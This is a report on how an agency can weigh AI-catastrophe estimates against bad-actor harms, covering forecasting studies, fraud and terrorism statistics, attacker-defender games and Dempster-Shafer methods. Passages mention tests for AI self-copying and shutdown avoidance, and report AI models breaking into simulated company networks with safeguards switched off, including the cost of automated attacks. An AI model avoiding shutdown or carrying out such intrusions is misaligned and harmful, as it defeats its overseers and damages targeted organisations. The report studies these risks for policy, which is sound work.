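Pooling forecasts did better than weighting them. The median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, a large gain. Individuals did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Such rules will miss the first catastrophe because they assume that the present state or trend will continue.

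### The sceptical and concerned groups

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides had not converged. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, all specialists whom the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement had recommended. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so their figures show the gap between two camps and do not represent experts in general. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

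In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the discussion was not what had changed their minds. Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement that remained, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Beliefs can also persist when opponents work together on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers in various fields described their own joint projects with opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and most of the others that it was complicated.

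The participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a demonstration would move them more than theory, and the concerned group said years of progress without one would reassure them. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair.

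The groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. They differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

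This also limits what we can conclude from the sceptics' poor record on AI benchmarks. They already expected very capable AI this century. They mainly doubted that it would adopt lethal goals, that it could easily kill everyone, and that society would respond inadequately. Faster progress on mathematics tests bears on those doubts only indirectly. If the sceptics are right about the timing, the agency can study the problem for decades before it spends heavily, but if the concerned group is right, it has to finish studying within a few budget cycles.

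### A panel of 272 experts

Extinction by 2100 is far removed from most decisions about next year's spending. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the five years from late 2025 and risks ranging from discrimination to weapons. It reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

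Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These figures are far above the tournament's, and much of the difference comes from how each defined "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and forecasters gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing that many deaths by 2030.

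The two parts of the threshold are also very unequal. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000, far less than rich countries spend to prevent one. The scale describes a $100 billion loss as "economic collapse", although that is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could reach the threshold at $20 billion a year. One panellist, writing about biased AI in hiring and lending, doubted that modest precautions could keep the damage below that figure. The researchers originally set the line at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

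Other ways to reach the top level involve no deaths or money, such as a "total surveillance state", a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world, or a general inability to tell what is true. Two experts who both answered 15% may therefore have had quite different disasters in mind, so the agency cannot read the 18 figures as probabilities of mass death.

Nor can it simply add them up. Suppose each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

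1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of happening and could only happen together, the chance of at least one happening would be 10%. They could not all be mutually exclusive, because their chances would add up to 180%. In the study's actual figures, the most likely risk has a 21.5% chance, so the chance of at least one catastrophe should be at least 21.5%. This minimum assumes that the estimates form a single consistent set of beliefs, but different experts rated different risks.

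The risks on the list overlap heavily. If a company rushed out an AI system to beat a rival, regulators failed to act, and a terrorist group used the system to make a germ, the resulting epidemic would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If there were only two possible disasters, each with a 10% chance and each falling under nine headings, the list would show 18 figures of 10%, but the chance of either happening would be no more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The published numbers therefore imply that the chance of at least one disaster is no lower than about a fifth, but they don't give a useful upper limit. If the risks were independent, the study's figures would put that chance above 90%, and it would be higher still if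 one disaster tended to happen in place of another.

The averages also hide disagreement. Experts differed most about how many points to put on catastrophe, especially for risks without precedent. In an invented panel where four-fifths of the members say 2% and the rest say 50%, the arithmetic mean is 11.6%, above the study's 10% mark, though most members think catastrophe very unlikely. Selection may raise the figures too, since people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks, and rate only the risks they work on, are probably more worried than their colleagues. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about the risk makes people worry, or because people who are already worried choose to learn about it.

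The ranking and the difference between the two scenarios are probably more useful to the agency than the probabilities themselves. The experts thought that sensible precautions would lower the largest risks by nine or ten percentage points, but they did not say which precautions or what these would cost.

### Can such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. They hold that a state restricting people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They identify three ways to justify a probability and find that all of them fail for existential catastrophe from AI.

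An inductive estimate is based on a reference class, which is the same as Knight's group of similar cases. Forecasters have compared AI catastrophe to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to learn whether anyone will build a superhuman AI or lose control of it. They grant that similarity is a matter of degree and that forecasters do well on some events that look unique.

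Forecasters reply that governments face many unprecedented events and have to judge their likelihood anyway. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the pooled chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before it began. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all forecasts of unprecedented events. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, because forecasters could draw on many past invasions and see troops at the border, and they have no comparable evidence for human extinction.

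A deductive estimate follows from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, know how size relates to frequency, and can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Comparable attempts for AI assume, for instance, that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier and does not address loss of control. Forecasters answer that everybody who takes a position has some model of how events will unfold, and that giving probabilities for its steps lets others criticize it. Two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10% can each say in advance how much an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would change their estimate.

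Splitting a forecast into steps can mislead if the steps are correlated. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied the chances together. Trump won the nomination. titotal suspects that the stages were correlated, since a candidate strong enough to pass the early ones was likely to pass the later ones too. If so, multiplying the chances made the estimate too low. But Silver had published the steps, so readers could see where the calculation went wrong.

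Only subjective judgement remains, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. They also argue that no track record can show skill at judging very rare events, so a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate cannot rely on a good record instead. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, while another knows it too but never answers below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly from zero to one, the two give different answers on only 1% of questions, and their scores on those differ only slightly. With the logarithmic score, the average difference over all questions is of the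 order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand, which is much smaller than the variation due to luck. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

In the example, the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, but no tournament comes near that number either. The objection therefore still holds, and the lack of a link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk strengthens it.

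They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to round up, because it imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. However, the benchmark results are evidence that forecasters underestimated at least the speed of progress.

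Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, gives a more practical defense of the numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that officials who debate these dangers already rely on unstated forecasts, and that the tournament made such beliefs explicit, even though both groups might be wrong. Verbal estimates are no safer than numbers, since people attach very different probabilities to a word like "unlikely". Giving separate figures for the evidence on each side, as Lohn suggests, would also show how much is unknown.

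Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, on which forecasters can build up a track record, and they want governments to prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That rule is reasonable for a ban but fits the agency's problem less well, because preparing for an epidemic restricts almost nobody and the agency must divide its budget whether or not anyone gives it a probability. If it spends nothing on the catastrophe because the estimates are unreliable, it is in practice estimating that the risk is too small to justify any spending, and that estimate also has no reference class, theory or track record behind it.

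## Measuring the harm done by bad actors

People who want the agency to deal with bad actors first often point out that it has records of what those actors do. These records are an advantage over estimates of AI catastrophe, but a smaller one than they seem, because they miss many victims and contain very few of the worst attacks.

### What the records count

The FBI's complaint centre keeps one of the largest official counts of online crime. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses. Reported losses were $4.2 billion in 2020. The complaints alone cannot show how much of the fivefold rise since then came from more crime and how much from more victims reporting it.

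The reported total for ransomware losses is plainly too low. The centre received 3,611 complaints, with losses of $32 million. That is about $9,000 per complaint, which is implausibly low for attacks that shut down factories and hospitals. The FBI says the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring outside firms to repair the damage. Some victims don't report a loss amount, and others go straight to a local field office, whose cases the centre does not count. Ranking crimes by reported loss would therefore understate the harm from ransomware, placing it well below lottery scams.

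The FBI's figure for AI-related losses, $893 million, depends on victims noticing the AI. Investment scams made up $632 million of it, while investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, which may be right, but the gap could also arise if most of the scammers had used no AI. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of them reported a loss.

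Analysts can estimate unreported losses only by assuming how many victims stay silent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud against American consumers, received reports of $2.4 billion lost by people aged 60 and over in 2024. It estimated the true figure at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. For consumers of all ages, its highest estimate was $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

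The Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) also gives the group's estimates for cryptocurrency, $80.7 billion, and for fraud that used AI, $6.3 billion. Each estimate is about seven times the FBI's figure, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to all of them. This is hard to justify for AI fraud, because even victims who report a scam may not know that the scammer used AI.

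Some harm from AI is never reported to the police, but public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather press reports of it. One entry may describe a death and another an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, so the number of entries doesn't measure lives or money lost. The number can also rise just because journalists take more interest in AI.

The FTC's highest estimate of fraud losses among older adults is only about eight times its lowest, while forecasters who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% differ by a factor of 250. More is known about fraud than about catastrophe, and the FTC can improve its estimates with a better survey of victims.

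### When a few events cause much of the harm

Even a complete record can mislead if the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up a large share of the total. The standard example is a power law. Suppose that every attack of some kind kills at least ten people, and that the chance of one killing more than x people is

P(X > x) = (x/10)^−1.4

An attack ten times as deadly is then about 25 times as rare. The average toll is 10 × 1.4/(1.4 − 1), or 35 deaths. One attack in a hundred kills more than 268 people. A power law keeps its shape above any starting point, so the average among these larger attacks is also 3.5 times their minimum, or about 939 deaths. In the long run, a thousand attacks kill 35,000 people, and the worst ten kill about 9,400, or 27% of the total.

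Under a power law with exponent a, here 1.4, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/a) of the harm. Small changes in the exponent greatly change that share. The table compares two power laws with an exponential distribution, whose tail thins out much faster.

| Pattern of deaths per attack | Average | One in 100 exceeds | Share of deaths from the worst 1% | Average without the worst 1% |
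|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.4 | 35 | 268 | 27% | 26 |
| Power law, exponent 1.1 | 110 | 658 | 66% | 38 |
| Exponential, starting from zero | 35 | 161 | 5.6% | 33 |

The last column matters most to an agency with a short record. If it has recorded 50 attacks, there is a 60% chance that none of them is among the worst 1%. With an exponent of 1.1, the agency would then estimate an average of about 38 deaths per attack, when the true average is 110. It would see no sign of the error in its record, and each further year without one of the worst attacks would make the low estimate seem better supported.

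Fraud losses are also uneven. About 6% of the people over 60 who complained to the FBI in 2025 had lost more than $100,000 each, and together they accounted for at least 16% of the money lost by that group. But no victim can lose much more than they own or can borrow, and there are hundreds of thousands of victims, so the yearly total does not depend on any one case. Losses from terrorism and attacks on shared computer systems have no such limit. One event can do more harm than years of ordinary ones, so averages of past harm are least reliable for these crimes.

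### How surprising was 9/11?

Terrorism has a longer record than AI misuse, so it is a fair test of how much can be learned about extreme attacks from a record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimated the probability, given all the other attacks, that at least one would be as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, in which they counted 2,749 deaths.

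They removed that attack from the data, which left the 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest. Then they fitted a curve only to attacks that had killed at least ten people, because the far more numerous small attacks would otherwise have determined its shape. A power law fitted well, and the chance of exceeding x deaths fell as x to the power −1.4. For attacks between countries, it fell only as x to the power −0.93, and a power law that declines this slowly has no finite average.

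A death toll of 2,749 is about 275 times the starting point of ten, so the chance that an attack with ten or more deaths would reach it is 275 to the power −1.4, or roughly one in 2,600. The database had about 1,000 such attacks, so the chance that at least one would reach 2,749 was about 32%.

That figure treats the exponent as known. To allow for error, Clauset and Woodard used a technique called the bootstrap. They drew 13,274 attacks at random from the record, with repeats allowed, fitted the curve again and recalculated the probability. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves with thinner tails, because they could not determine from statistical tests which of the three was right.

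| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical fluke. *The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six discussions of the paper, several of which disputed this conclusion.

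Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case. Using the 853 attacks that killed more than ten people, they estimated the probability of a 9/11-sized attack at about 9%. The estimate fell to 1% using the 102 attacks that killed more than 50, and to practically zero using the 33 that killed more than 100. They suspected that the largest attacks come from a different process than smaller ones. Similarly, the heaviest rain in the southern United States comes mostly from tropical storms, so studying ordinary thunderstorms would reveal little about it.

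Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in the estimate for attacks with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had calculated a 37% chance that these attacks would produce a death toll like that of 9/11, using a curve that fitted medium-sized bombings well but didn't fit the 40 to 50 deadliest. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the probability fell to about 4%.

Clauset and Woodard replied in a rejoinder that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen events can fit chance patterns in the data. The power law was also the only candidate with a published explanation of why attack sizes should follow it. But they acknowledged that statisticians had no settled way to choose where the tail begins or to compare curves fitted to samples of different sizes.

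The occurrence of 9/11 is evidence against a curve that makes it practically impossible. The critics can reply that a separate process produced 9/11, but then the record of ordinary attacks gives little guidance about the next extreme one. On either view, 40 years of data on more than 13,000 attacks leave the probability of the worst case somewhere between about zero and a third. The intervals in the table are also less reliable than they appear. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data and found that in two of six set-ups its 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

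Forecasts of harm also depend on the number of future attacks, which is unknown. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 at between 4%, assuming 400 deadly attacks a year, and 94%, assuming 10,000. With 2,000 a year, close to the level of 2007, the three curves gave 19% to 46%. White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show that past records can be a poor basis for such forecasts. In 1864 no president had yet been assassinated, so the record implied none in the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902 the previous 40 years implied about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

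By the usual counts, no terrorist attack in the forecast decade killed as many people as 9/11. But in August 2014 Islamic State killed, by one estimate, about 3,000 members of the Yazidi minority within days around Sinjar, and most lists treat this as genocide rather than as a single terrorist attack. Schoenberg (2013) had warned that analysts may class the same violence as terrorism or as war depending on their politics, and that it is hard to tell where one event ends and another begins. Whether a forecast event has happened can therefore depend on how analysts label it.

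### Attackers respond to defences

The database also leaves out attacks that never took place. Gill (2013) pointed out that terrorists cancel or change plans, and that governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. Clauset and Woodard agreed that their probabilities depend on the prevention efforts made during those 40 years. A small number of successful attacks may mean that few people want to attack, or that the defences work. If the agency cuts a defence because few attacks succeed, more may succeed afterwards.

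Security agencies often calculate the risk to a target as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the chance that someone attacks it, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The formula suits storms, because a storm doesn't search for the lowest sea wall. An attacker does search, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat.

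Suppose a gang of hackers can attack a bank, where a successful attack would cause $100 million of damage, or a hospital, where it would cause $80 million. Either attack has a 50% chance of success, and the gang always picks the target with the higher expected damage. Every attack on record is therefore against the bank. The agency can lower the chance of success by a total of 40 percentage points, either at one target or divided between them.

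| Where the agency spends | Expected damage at the bank | Expected damage at the hospital | What the gang does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $50 million | $40 million | Attacks the bank |
| Only on the bank | $10 million | $40 million | Attacks the hospital |
| On both, 23 points at the bank and 17 at the hospital | $27 million | $27 million | Gains equally from either |

An analyst who estimates the threat from past attacks would expect the second plan to save $40 million per attack. It saves only $10 million, because the gang attacks the hospital instead. The third plan saves $23 million, although the record contains no hospital attacks to justify spending money on the hospital.

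The same fault appeared in American planning against bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment that used a long event tree. Experts gave probabilities to technical failures and to terrorists' decisions, such as which germ to use. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008. Its committee objected that a terrorist, unlike a pump that fails to start, can find out which precautions the government has taken and choose a different germ. The committee also found mathematical mistakes and far more detail than the data could support. It advised the department to correct these faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

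The main alternative comes from game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others will choose. In the simplest version, the defender moves first, and the attacker observes the defences and picks the attack that best serves their aims. The analyst works out the attacker's best attack against each possible set of defences, then recommends the set that leaves the attacker with the least to gain. The third plan for the bank and the hospital was chosen this way.

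Game theory can also show when one country's defence makes another less safe. White cites work from 2005 in which Arce and Sandler compared guarding one's own territory with attacking a terrorist group directly. Guarding can divert an attack to a neighbour, whereas weakening the group protects every country it threatens. Each government therefore has a reason to spend too much on guarding and to leave attacking the group to others. A national agency that counts only attacks at home would record the diverted attack as a success.

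These models replace the probabilities of an attacker's choices with assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, and those can be wrong too. Gill argued that terrorists kill mainly to make people feel that their government cannot protect them. In May 2013 two men murdered an off-duty soldier in Woolwich, London, and people in Western countries paid far more attention to the murder than to attacks that had killed 449 people in Iraq a week earlier. Analysts who assume that terrorists try to maximise deaths may therefore protect the wrong places. A model of a perfectly informed attacker also exaggerates the danger from criminals who are lazy or badly informed. The basic model assumes that an attack will happen, so analysts must still estimate how many people will attack.

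### What AI adds

AI may give bad actors abilities they did not have when records of harm began. Researchers can measure parts of this added ability by experiment before any harm occurs.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on AI assistance in biology. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that resemble stages in making a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

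This is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI did get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

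The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But those models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to carry out a project from start to finish. People with training might also benefit more, since they can recognise a wrong answer.

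The trial also measured only the chance of success, one of the factors that Murray and colleagues multiply to estimate the harm from misuse. No trial can show how many people will try to start an epidemic or how many people a release would kill.

Evidence on hacking is more direct, because an AI system can carry out the whole attack itself. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first AI model to take over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at a task the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. That network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built harder ones, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both of these OpenAI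 models had broken into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attacks on the network. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, the lowest rate consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. Because the test used only one network, it cannot show what share of real companies the model could break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Britain's science department and its National Cyber Security Centre had already warned in June, in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of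 real use.

The cost may matter as much as the success rate. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If a typical attempt on a real company cost $200 and one in a hundred worked, a gang with $100,000 could make 500 attempts and expect five break-ins without employing a skilled hacker. Whether that happens depends on whether criminals can obtain such a model without its safeguards, and on how quickly companies use similar models to find their own weaknesses. After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

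The test therefore gives the agency no estimate of future losses, but it does make past losses a less reliable guide to them. The FBI's loss figures for 2025 come from a year in which no model the institute had tested could complete even the easier network. An agency that projects next year's hacking losses from those figures assumes that attackers' tools will improve about as slowly as before.

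## Describing ignorance without a single probability

A tennis fan estimates the chance that the player who serves first will win each of three matches. In one match, she knows the players are about equally good. In another, she has never heard of either player. In the last, she has heard that one player is far better, but not which one. She answers 50% each time. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin devised this example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes. If the first server wins the opening set 6–0, the fan should raise her estimate somewhat for the evenly matched players and almost to certainty for the mismatched ones.

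An estimate of 1% can be well supported or a guess. Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with ordinary probabilities, can describe this difference by how far new evidence would move each estimate. But an agency that calculates an expected value today treats the two estimates alike.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, showed that people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. Many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow", which they know covers 60 marbles, than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*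 (2014) calls the pattern robust, though some experiments have found it less often. One rival explanation is that people suspect the person offering the bet knows what is in the urn.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's die has three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. He calls the share of faces known to have a star, 1/6, Belief, and the share that could have one, 4/6, Plausibility. He also gives the probability of a star for an observer who assumes the visible faces are typical, which is 1/3. The terms Belief and Plausibility come from a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976.

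In ordinary probability theory, an analyst divides a total weight of one among single outcomes. In Dempster and Shafer's theory, the analyst can also put weight on a set of outcomes, to show that the evidence points to the set but not to any one member. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the definitions. If m(B) is the weight on the set B, then

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that lies wholly inside A

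Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that overlaps A

It follows that Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). For the die, the weights are 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank", so Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. Belief in a star and Belief in a blank add up to one half. The other half, the weight on "star or blank", is ignorance.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves the claim. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a suspect. The Belief in guilt is 0.8, but the Belief in innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Pearl also saw a drawback in this measure, since someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. Similarly, an agency preparing for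 a catastrophe usually wants to know how likely the catastrophe is.

### Three numbers instead of one

Lohn suggests writing an expert's assessment as [C, N, I]: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in the catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. To turn the triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

p = C / (C + N)

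Two experts with the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both assign catastrophe a probability of 0.25. The first thinks the evidence is complete and favours safety by three to one, so the Plausibility of catastrophe is only 0.25 and more research would waste money. The second has hardly any evidence, so the Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker should treat the second expert's 0.25 as provisional and ask what research could support a better estimate.

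The second figure is also fragile because Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same ratio as the evidence at hand. This means 0.4% of the evidence determines the answer. If the analyst instead divides the missing evidence equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the first expert's probability stays at 0.25 but the second's rises to 0.499.

An expert who says "25%" may mean neither triplet. Some people say "probability" when they mean the strength of the case for something, which would make the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. Lohn therefore recommends that officials keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it will not. These answers are also guesses, and experts have had less practice giving them than probabilities.

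### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose expert A assigns a weight of 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while expert B assigns 20% and 80%. Neither assigns any weight to ignorance. Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources and multiplies their weights.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
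| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The total conflict, K, is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. The analyst discards it and divides what remains by 1 − K, so the weights again add up to one. Belief in the catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. This is lower than either expert's figure because each expert supplies separate evidence against the catastrophe.

If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% instead represent ignorance, their judgments do not conflict, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, with a Plausibility of 1. The answers "15%" and "20%" can therefore combine to 4% or to 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the rest. An agency that collects only those two answers cannot tell which result is right.

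Both results require the experts' evidence to be independent. If the two experts have read the same papers, as people who study AI catastrophe often have, multiplying their weights counts those papers twice. For such cases, Lohn recommends a form of geometric averaging, which keeps the result close to the experts' own figures.

Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when sources conflict strongly. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson repeat, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The analyst discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what remains, so Belief in the tumour becomes 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

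Each doctor ruled out the other's diagnosis completely, so if both are right about that, only the tumour is left. The mistake is to treat the doctors as infallible. If the analyst assumes each is only 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, the rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to the tumour and 5% to ignorance. The computer scientist Ron Yager proposed another remedy, which is to count conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. Belief in the tumour is then 0.0001, although its Plausibility is one. For experts A and B, Yager's rule gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

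Lohn concedes that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Pearl was more critical, arguing that belief functions gave people a rich language for describing evidence but that beliefs updated this way could not support rational decisions. The agency can accept both points if it uses the triplets to question its experts and not to calculate a budget.

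### Sets of probabilities

Another approach keeps ordinary probability but considers every probability distribution that the evidence allows. The analyst reports the lowest and highest probability these distributions give each event. For the die, the interval runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same as Belief and Plausibility.

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, explain that every Belief function gives the lower limits of some set of probabilities, but that some sets have lower limits no Belief function can express. In a simple case from Pearl, exactly one of three events will happen, and the analyst knows only that none has a probability above one half. Each event then has Belief zero and Plausibility one half, so each pair of events must have Belief one half. Since the single events have no weight, each pair needs its own weight of one half. The three weights would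 add up to 1.5, but the total must be one.

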